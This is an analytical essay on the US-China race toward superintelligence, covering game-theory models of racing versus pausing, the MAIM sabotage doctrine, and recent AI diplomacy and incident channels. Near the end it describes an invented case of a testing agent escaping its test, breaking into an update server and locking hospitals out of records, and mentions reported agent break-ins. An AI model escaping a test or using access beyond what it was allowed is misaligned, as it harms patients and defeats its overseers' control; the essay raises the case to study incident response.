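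Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25 per cent. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It is careful while the other accelerates | 30 | 10 |

With a cost of 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, a country does best to be careful if its rival is careful too, so it is a trust game. The game changes from one type to the other when the cost, *c*, equals (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), which is 20 here.

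In Abraham and colleagues' model, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however great the potential harm. This result depends on the questionable assumption that one country's acceleration creates all of the danger, so a second country can accelerate without adding to it. If two reckless programmes are more dangerous than one, great enough potential harm would persuade a country to hold back even if its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing the assumption could change the result.

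*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma, but measures a state's welfare as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do, so a state that slows down for safety can only lose. Because the dilemma is built into the model, it is not evidence that states actually face one.

The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a simpler test of whether a state would gain by breaking an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence. A state that breaks the agreement risks a catastrophe for a chance at victory. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. If the two are equally large, the threshold is 50 per cent. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect this calculation,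 because a state that breaks the agreement alone will not lose. Fear of a rival's victory can still keep a race going once both states are in it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) also see a trust dilemma. They argue that the beliefs that make a state want to race also imply that a race is extremely dangerous. The most important of these beliefs is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage.

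The remedy depends on which game states are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state wants to race even when it is certain that its rival is holding back. Rivals therefore have to change the rewards, for example by punishing a state that races or sharing the winner's gains. In a trust game, good evidence that the other side is holding back may be enough.

Countries also face this choice more than once. Abraham and colleagues add a version in which countries choose a route and keep to it until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the example with a cost of 10, if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, being careful is stable if it earns at least 1.1 more a year than accelerating alone. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 10 more a year. So cooperation gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. But it is doubtful that careful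 development earns more at all, since a company that hurries can usually start selling sooner.

Repetition has a worse effect in a later RAND model, presented in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The model starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides end up sabotaging each other, and repeated play makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared risks that build up over time.

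### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be before a selfish state prefers to pause. Two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. The model uses five quantities:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead matters.
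- *s* is the chance that the winner's system is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- *C* is the cost of losing control. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states.

If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

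where exp(*y*) means 2.718… to the power *y*. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*B*), where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

State *i*, facing state *j*, then expects

Pr(*i* wins) × [*s*<sub>i</sub> − (1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>)*C*] + Pr(*i* loses) × [*s*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*<sub>j</sub>)*C*].

Comparing racing with pausing gives two thresholds for each state. Let *q* be its chance of winning when both make the same choice, which is *P* for the leader and 1 − *P* for the laggard. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

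*C* ≥ [*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × (1 − *q*) − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause only when

*C* ≥ [*sW* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (exp(*B*) − 1) × (1 − *q*) − 1.

In this example, *W* = 1, *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, so *B* = 1.5, and the states are level. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe victory and there is no catastrophe. A state that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time. This raises its chance of a safe victory to 69.5 per cent but creates a 12.3 per cent chance of catastrophe. The 19.5-point gain in the chance of a safe victory is worth the risk only if *C* is below 19.5 ÷ 12.3, or about 1.59.

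If the rival is already racing, pausing achieves much less. The rival will probably win, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 per cent to 12.3 per cent. The pausing state's chance of a safe victory falls from 42.5 per cent to 18.2 per cent. A state should therefore pause only if *C* is above about 8.86.

When the states are evenly matched, both race if *C* is below about 1.59 and both pause if it is above 8.86. Between those values they are in a trust game, where each pauses only if the other does. Defeat is worth 0 here, so a *C* of 8.86 means that a catastrophe is almost nine times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

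A lead changes this. With Δ = 0.2 the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both make the same choice, and still wins 62 per cent of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. It therefore does better to pause, even alone, once *C* is above about 1.35. The laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing against a leader that has paused, and this is worth the risk until *C* reaches about 3.56. Between these values the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.56 both pause without needing to trust each other.

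A smaller prize also reduces the incentive to race. If *W* is 0.7, because the loser can share in the benefits or has less to fear, the thresholds at parity fall to about 0.81 and 5.91. When a catastrophe is worth −1, for example, states race if the winner takes everything but are in a trust game if *W* is 0.7. Doubling σ to 0.2 while keeping *W* at 1 has a larger effect, because racing then gives less of an advantage.

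| | Both race | In between | Both pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 1.59 | Trust game | *C* above 8.86 |
| Leader 0.2 ahead, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 1.35 | Leader pauses, laggard races | *C* above 3.56 |
| Level, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 0.81 | Trust game | *C* above 5.91 |
| Level, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* below 0.76 | Trust game | *C* above 2.16 |

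In all these formulas, *W* and *C* matter only through the ratio *W* ÷ (1 + *C*), the gap between victory and defeat divided by the gap between victory and catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues call this ratio enmity. A government can therefore make a pause more attractive either by making defeat less frightening or by convincing its rival that a catastrophe would be worse.

### How much weight can the thresholds bear?

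The thresholds are less precise than they look. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent risk of racing from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. An earlier survey found an average probability of 31 per cent for a bad or extremely bad outcome. The typical estimate for human extinction was about 5 per cent. The survey questions were about advanced AI in general, not about two states racing to superintelligence with ordinary precautions, so 15 per cent is only a reasonable guess.

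Surprisingly, a higher risk from racing makes a state less willing to pause alone in this model. If racing carries a 5 per cent risk, the thresholds at parity are about 2.93 and 5.16. If it carries a 30 per cent risk, they are 0.58 and 21.3. The second threshold, for pausing alone, rises because *s* also determines how much speed a racing state gains, so a riskier race is automatically a faster one. In reality a state might take a large risk and gain hardly any time.

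The word "pause" is also misleading, because when both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, and it is perfectly safe. This is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium. A real moratorium would delay the benefits, perhaps for decades, and would not guarantee perfect safety afterwards. The delay and the remaining risk both make pausing less attractive than the thresholds suggest.

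The model's result for a laggard that is far behind is also doubtful. With a lead of 0.4, the laggard races until *C* reaches about 4.09, which is higher than the value at which it stops with a lead of 0.2. Stafford and colleagues find instead that a hopeless laggard gives up. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, so a laggard that will almost certainly lose adds almost no danger by racing.

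Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision, which they acknowledge as a limitation. *C* might deter a state from starting a race but fail to stop a race already under way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models states that are already racing. If whoever deploys first has a 30 per cent chance of destroying both states, a state that expects its rival to deploy tomorrow faces the same risk whether it waits or deploys today, but it can win only by deploying today. Because the expected cost of catastrophe is the same either way, even the risk of extinction does not deter the state from deploying.

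This is an extreme version of the result in Roussel and colleagues' model, where pausing lowers the risk by only 2.7 points if the rival is already racing. The cancellation is complete only if the rival is sure to deploy and is exactly as dangerous. The choice is different for a careful leader facing a reckless laggard, or for a state that can persuade its rival to stop. Tan still gives a good reason to seek an agreement early, before each side assumes the other will deploy.

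A pause can also become less stable while it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposal in which the United States and China stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040. If the compute available to each side doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold by 2040. A secret training run that would have taken 320 days at the start would then take 10, leaving far less time to detect it. So even if a state was right to pause in 2035, relying on the same agreement in 2039 could be a mistake.

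Models that treat each country as a single player also leave out the politics and competition inside it. A president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about a catastrophe in ten, and companies in the same country race each other. The US and Chinese governments could both want a pause while their companies keep cutting corners on safety. But a government can regulate its own companies, so the race between them is a smaller obstacle than the rivalry between states.

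The assumption that both sides know *C* and agree on it may be the weakest. If they disagree, one government's doubt about the danger can be enough to make both race. Suppose the states are level, *W* is 1, and one government puts *C* at 5 while the other puts it at 1. The second will race whatever the first does, since 1 is below 1.59. The first can foresee this and will race too, since 5 is below 8.86.

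Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. Much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks and several founded safety institutes. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. This is a reason to check the paper's reading of the trend, though it does not affect the mathematics. Washington has since embraced the race but also agreed on an incident channel with China, so it is hard to say whether its *C* has risen or fallen.

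Even a rough estimate of *C* would be useful, because *C* determines how sure a state must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. At parity with *W* = 1, a state that puts *C* at 2 should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will. The threshold falls to 31 per cent if the state puts *C* at 4. If it puts *C* at 1, it should not pause even if it is certain that its rival will.

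## Threats of sabotage as a restraint

A state that doubts its rival will pause can threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project instead of racing it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a doctrine on this threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Schmidt used to run Google. The paper calls the doctrine mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

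### How the threat would work

Suppose state B learns that state A is close to building superintelligence. If A keeps control of it, A may be able to dominate B. If A loses control, the system may endanger both. B's survival is at risk either way, so B disables the project. A can foresee this, so it does not try to build superintelligence.

The threatened attacks escalate in steps. B first secretly disrupts A's training runs, then attacks A's computers openly, then physically damages data centres, and finally threatens things that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the mildest step gives A a chance to back down.

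The threat of sabotage could make holding back the safer choice for a state. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the US government believes that its own project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in loss of control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. If it could hold back and still stop a Chinese project by sabotage three times out of four, the 20 per cent would fall to 5. Holding back would then be safer, unless the sabotage added more than five percentage points of risk of an equally bad war.

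MAIM is both a prediction about what states will do and a recommendation, and one can accept either without the other. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming that the ones before it are true:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70 per cent).
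- China will then do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The numbers are guesses, but they show that the prediction can be unlikely even if each step is likely.

### Why a race invites attack

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would let a state neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. They argue that if China believed this too, it would have to treat an American project as a threat to its survival and act before the project succeeded. It might gamble that a limited attack would not lead to nuclear war, since the United States also wants to avoid one. In one war game they cite, the players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

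They think a state could race without much risk of attack in only three situations. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they are not racing and the state has no need to race either. It might keep the project secret, but rivals can watch its electricity use, its supply chains and its researchers. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

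The United States gains little by racing if China can steal its models, but preventing theft gives China more reason to attack. Moving a project to one heavily guarded site to keep spies out also gives an attacker a single target.

This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, but it hardly applies to the slower contest that Sacks describes, because no state would start a war to stop a rival from selling more software.

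*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes a preventive attack more likely. On whether the race raises the risk of war, the newsletter Import AI sums up the answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". The newsletter points out that this creates a problem for people who advise governments, because a government that takes warnings about superintelligence seriously may become more careful but also has more reason to attack a rival.

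### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ, because the differences show which nuclear policies will not work for AI. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in several ways.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
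| --- | --- | --- |
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project |
| What triggers the threat | A nuclear attack | Research that could lead to superintelligence |
| When the state acts | After the rival attacks | Before the rival can use its AI |
| What the rival loses | Far more than it could gain | Time and equipment |

Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace held because each side could survive a first strike and hit back, so neither could gain by attacking. Under MAIM, both sides have to stay ready to strike first.

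Defenders of MAIM accept part of this. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that MAIM works by preemption, and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The paper therefore rejects the objection that a state might not know whom to retaliate against, since sabotage can delay a project even if nobody finds out who did it. But the United States and China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

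The more serious difference is that AI research has no event as clear-cut as a missile launch to trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Companies will probably approach that point gradually. AI might do 60 per cent of a company's research one year, 80 per cent the next and 95 per cent the year after. If China would attack at 80 per cent and the United States thinks the line is at 100, the United States could provoke an attack while believing it was well short of the line. It is also unclear whether Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model would cross the line.

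Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats often work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly which attacks would count. The law also uses vague words such as "reasonable". In their view, rivals can start with a roughly defined limit and clarify it through talks.

These examples are weaker than they look. A state loses little by staying far from any attack on American power stations, but to stay far from a vague line in AI research, it would have to stop its companies from doing profitable work. People who disagree about what is "reasonable" can also go to court.

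### Can a rival see the danger in time?

B has to find A's project, judge how dangerous it is, and act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja think finding it is easy, because frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and produce so much heat that they are hard to hide underground. Most AI companies also have poor security. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reply that a state might conceal some data centres or spread the work across many of them.

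Even if B finds the building, it may not learn much about the model inside. David Abecassis makes this point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. A foreign spy would have to judge the model better than its own developers, who cannot predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model can also gain abilities after training when developers give it new tools.

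*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that B could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because B needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Spying might get around this by giving B enough evidence to make a first demand, but B would be acting on poor information. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

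B also needs time. Suppose it takes 30 days to notice that A has fully automated its research, 20 days to decide what to do and 10 days to act. B can easily intervene if A then needs a year to reach superintelligence, but will be too late if A needs only six weeks. Abecassis thinks it could happen that fast, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. A rival would then have plenty of time to attack but little reason to, because no single step would give the leading state an overwhelming lead. So MAIM works best if AI improves fast enough to frighten a rival but slowly enough for the rival to respond. Delaney thinks progress over months to years would meet both conditions, but nobody can count on that pace.

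Abecassis would put the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. A rival could observe either far more easily than the automation of research. But the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits, and governments would have to agree to the earlier line before they had seen the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines if a line at recursion proves too late.

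### Would sabotage work?

Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Attacks on hardware are also unreliable. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged the machines Iran used to enrich uranium but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point to an easier target, the supply of advanced chips, which they think a powerful state could block for months or years.

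Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a project than to stop it. If each attack sets A back a month and B can manage one every two months, a project that would have taken one year takes two. If A does the same to B, both slow down and neither falls behind. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never stopped them. A few games are weak evidence, though, especially as the players had to guess how well sabotage would work.

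Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if A carries on. A would have to spend money on protection, and if it refused all talks, B would learn something about A's intentions. The extra year could also be valuable if somebody used it to make AI safer. But this defends sabotage more than deterrence, since a government that expects to dominate the world will not give up just because the project will take twice as long.

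To deter such a government, B would probably have to threaten more than the project, such as other parts of A's economy. Abecassis thinks this would make MAIM much more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a similar problem if A learns to protect its projects against covert sabotage, because missile strikes would then be the only threat B could make.

MAIM therefore depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Delaney says that its supporters might not want companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, since weaker security lets rivals monitor projects and sabotage them without missiles. This is a serious drawback, because criminals can probably also steal a model from a company that China can sabotage.

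### Would anyone believe the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that A would take the threat seriously. Most people regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. In 2018 the US government said that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that sabotage was a greater risk than American dominance. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

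Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ideas about what is acceptable shift when the stakes do, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. B can also show it is serious by starting with small attacks.

B's decision depends on five things. Let *p* be the chance that A's project would let A dominate B, and *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this. Let *w* be the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war. If *D* is how bad domination would be for B and *N* is how bad the war would be, attacking is worthwhile only if

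*p* × *s* × *D* > *w* × *N*.

Suppose *p* is 50 per cent, *s* is 40 per cent and *w* is 10 per cent. Attacking is then worthwhile if domination would be more than half as bad as nuclear war. If *p* is only 5 per cent, domination would have to be more than five times as bad as nuclear war. So two ministers who agree about the danger of war could give opposite advice because they disagree about A's research. That research is also what B finds hardest to observe.

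The chance of war is also hard to limit. The data centres that train AI may also serve banks, hospitals or the armed forces, so A could see an attack on them as the start of a wider war. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should build AI data centres in remote places, away from other important infrastructure.

Wildeford and Delaney also describe the opposite policy, in which the United States strengthens its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They admit that this is risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. The worst case would be for China to adopt MAIM and the United States to adopt this policy, because China would then have threatened sabotage and the United States would have promised to retaliate. MAIM also gives A a reason to hurry because, as Mazarr points out, a state that reached superintelligence before the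 attack could prevent it.

### A data centre fails during a crisis

In an imaginary crisis, Chinese warships have surrounded Taiwan, and a data centre in Texas fails while an American company is training its best model there. Thousands of chips have overheated. The cause could be faulty cooling software, criminals, one of the company's own AI agents or a foreign government.

Suppose that in a normal month such a failure has a 1 per cent chance of happening by accident and a 0.1 per cent chance of happening through sabotage. If a failure occurs, the chance that it was sabotage is about 9 per cent. Now suppose China has announced that it will sabotage dangerous AI projects, and the crisis has raised the monthly chance of sabotage to 3 per cent. The chance that the same failure was sabotage is then 75 per cent. If states adopt MAIM, they will therefore find it harder to believe that a real accident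 was not sabotage.

China might use the incident channel to deny responsibility. This would not reassure Washington much, because China would probably say the same if it were responsible. Russia could also be responsible. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it cannot compete in any other way.

If China did cause the damage but it looks like an accident, the company will repair it and start again without learning that it had crossed a line. If China admits responsibility, Washington will understand the warning but also know whom to retaliate against. So Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a state can delay a project anonymously, but it cannot use an anonymous attack as a warning. Even if China admitted the attack, Washington might misread the warning in this crisis and think the attack was really about Taiwan.

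An undetected attack could also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems. Both sides might then expect to win.

Washington could wait for evidence before responding. Waiting would be much easier if the company could move its work to another data centre, and much harder if the country's entire lead in AI depended on the one in Texas.

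### Resilience instead of threats

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead favors deterring attacks by making American AI resilient enough to survive them. Mazarr's similar alternative is for the United States to disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, watch rivals' progress closely, and avoid falling far behind. He also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. If both sides believed that promise, an accident would be the more likely explanation in the Texas case.

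But the promise would be least reliable if the United States suddenly gained a decisive advantage, which is when it would matter most. China could no longer make the United States keep its word, and it could not have stopped a resilient American project beforehand. Mazarr's plan therefore suits a world in which AI improves gradually, as he expects, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want to prepare for a sudden jump.

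According to Mazarr, neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in terms of MAIM yet. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition. Mazarr wrote this before November 2026, when *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion, though that article did not propose attacking data centres.

Abecassis asks why states have not already threatened or sabotaged each other's AI projects, apart from imposing export controls. Their leaders may not believe superintelligence is close, or may think an attack is too risky. Hendrycks and Khoja expect military hackers to prepare for such attacks anyway, as part of their normal work. Secret preparations would make sabotage easier in a crisis, but would not deter a rival that did not know about them.

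## What rivals can agree on

Rivals that prepare to sabotage each other can still cooperate, because some useful agreements need very little trust. One way to measure that trust is by how likely a rival must be to do its part for a state to benefit from joining. If the state gains *g* when the rival does its part and loses *l* when it doesn't, that probability must be above *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*). The table uses a gain of 10 and invented losses.

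| Form of cooperation | What a state loses if its rival cheats | Loss | How sure it must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps a state takes alone | Nothing, because it asked for nothing in return | 0 | 0% |
| Exchange of warnings | A little information and some pride | 1 | 9% |
| Shared research | Know-how that the rival may use for something else | 5 | 33% |
| Mutual limits | Perhaps its lead | 30 | 75% |

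The last figure is close to the 79 per cent that Roussel and colleagues' model produced in one case. But a state needs no trust to accept a limit it would keep anyway, and most of the limits Washington and Beijing have discussed so far are of this kind.

### Steps a state takes alone

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An executive order in June had already required federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion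 piece, the scheme is mainly about cybersecurity and rules out compulsory licences.

China relies more on compulsion. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, though much of the assessment concerns political content. A Chinese standards committee has since drawn up a separate tier for models trained with about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has adopted a policy of testing its models for extremely dangerous abilities before release.

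GCSP sees governments converging on the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. This fairly describes what governments have written, but the examples range from laws in force to a discussion draft in the US Congress, and governments with similar published rules can enforce them very differently.

Each country can take these precautions without the other's permission, and each benefits from the other's. But a government acting alone tends to take only the precautions that benefit its own country enough to justify them. In the earlier example of states A and B, an honest auditor who counted only A's interests would tell A to deploy its system, even though this would leave the two states worse off combined.

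### Two accounts of one agreement

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the US side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a way to manage a dangerous technology. China treated them more like the old climate talks, as part of what holds the relationship together. An unrelated dispute could therefore interrupt the AI talks too, since China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

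In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. It was already American policy, so Washington gave up nothing by agreeing. The accounts offered no way to verify the commitment and did not address how far AI may shape the information a president uses to make the decision.

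At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds that both claimed "stability", but Washington presented it as a list of deals and Beijing as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

The most concrete step came on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. The Chinese text, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), covers AI in three sentences. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints it alongside the American text.

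| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless as long as both terms cover the same systems. It matters more that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side must tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

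The two governments may also be worried about different things. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Preventing misuse takes police work and controls on access. The American text uses the word "incidents", which could include misuse but fits accidents better.

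The two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank, who sees an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship. But if an AI agent attacks something during a military crisis, officials will have to decide quickly which line to use, since the attack may at first look like either an AI emergency or a military one.

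### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda for the talks in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text that the Treasury released, lists three items:

- exchanging good practice in testing advanced models before release;
- keeping human judgement in command of the technology;
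- setting up a direct channel so that each country can promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

China's state news agency covered the same speech. Its report, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions the dialogue but not the channel. It is a short report on a gala dinner, so the omission may mean nothing.

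Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new restrictions on chips. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. At the same meeting he rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). In September he had agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

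These positions are compatible because a warning line imposes no rules on American companies. But Trump's opposition to rules still limits how far the talks can go while he is president. China's foreign ministry says the UN should remain the main forum for governing AI.

Neither government has put the most ambitious result of the Shenzhen meeting in a written statement. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His wording shifts in the remarks that AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

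The first version would forbid missile batteries that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because they make a military decision without a person. Ships and bases rely on these defences when they have only seconds to respond. The last version would allow them, and would also allow a swarm of drones to choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack. The presidents more likely meant the last version, because it would require almost nothing of either side.

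Even a clear written promise would be hard to check, since a software update could let a weapon operate without a human overnight. The agreement may still be useful because an American officer who opposes automating a decision can now cite the president, as a cabinet member has announced the agreement publicly. A Chinese officer would have more trouble, because Xi has said only that AI should stay under human control in his published remarks.

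### An agent disrupts hospitals

An invented case makes the incident channel easier to judge. An American company is testing an agent that looks for faults in medical software. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, the agent escapes the test, breaks into a supplier's update server and locks the staff of forty hospitals in Guangdong out of their patient records. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, and no one at the company knows what the agent has done.

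*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* mentions that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission in June 2026.

Bessent described a channel through which a country warns of incidents involving its own models. In this case Washington would have to call, but it couldn't do so until the company had noticed and reported the problem. OpenAI took more than a week to connect the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. Beijing would know much sooner, because since November 2025 Chinese rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. So the victim's government should probably call first and ask whether the other country's models were involved.

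Washington could then ask a handful of companies to search their records for the affected hospitals' addresses, which might take a day. For this to work, the channel needs an official in Washington who can reach the right engineer at each company in the middle of the night, which depends on American rules and not on China.

GCSP proposes that companies report critical incidents within about 72 hours, as New York's AI law requires. That is reasonable for a written report to a regulator, but patients could die in the first six hours. A workable rule would require a government to call the other government as soon as it had good reason to suspect that one of its country's systems was involved, and to send a fuller account within a few days. There must be no penalty for a false alarm, or officials will wait until they are certain.

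The hospitals need to know which accounts and addresses the agent is using, what it has changed, whether it is still running and how to shut it out. They do not need the model's weights or a description of how it found the fault. The Chinese government will also want to know whether anyone in the US government ordered the attack. The company could hand over the agent's written reasoning as evidence, but this could reveal what the model can do, and a suspicious government would say the Americans had forged it.

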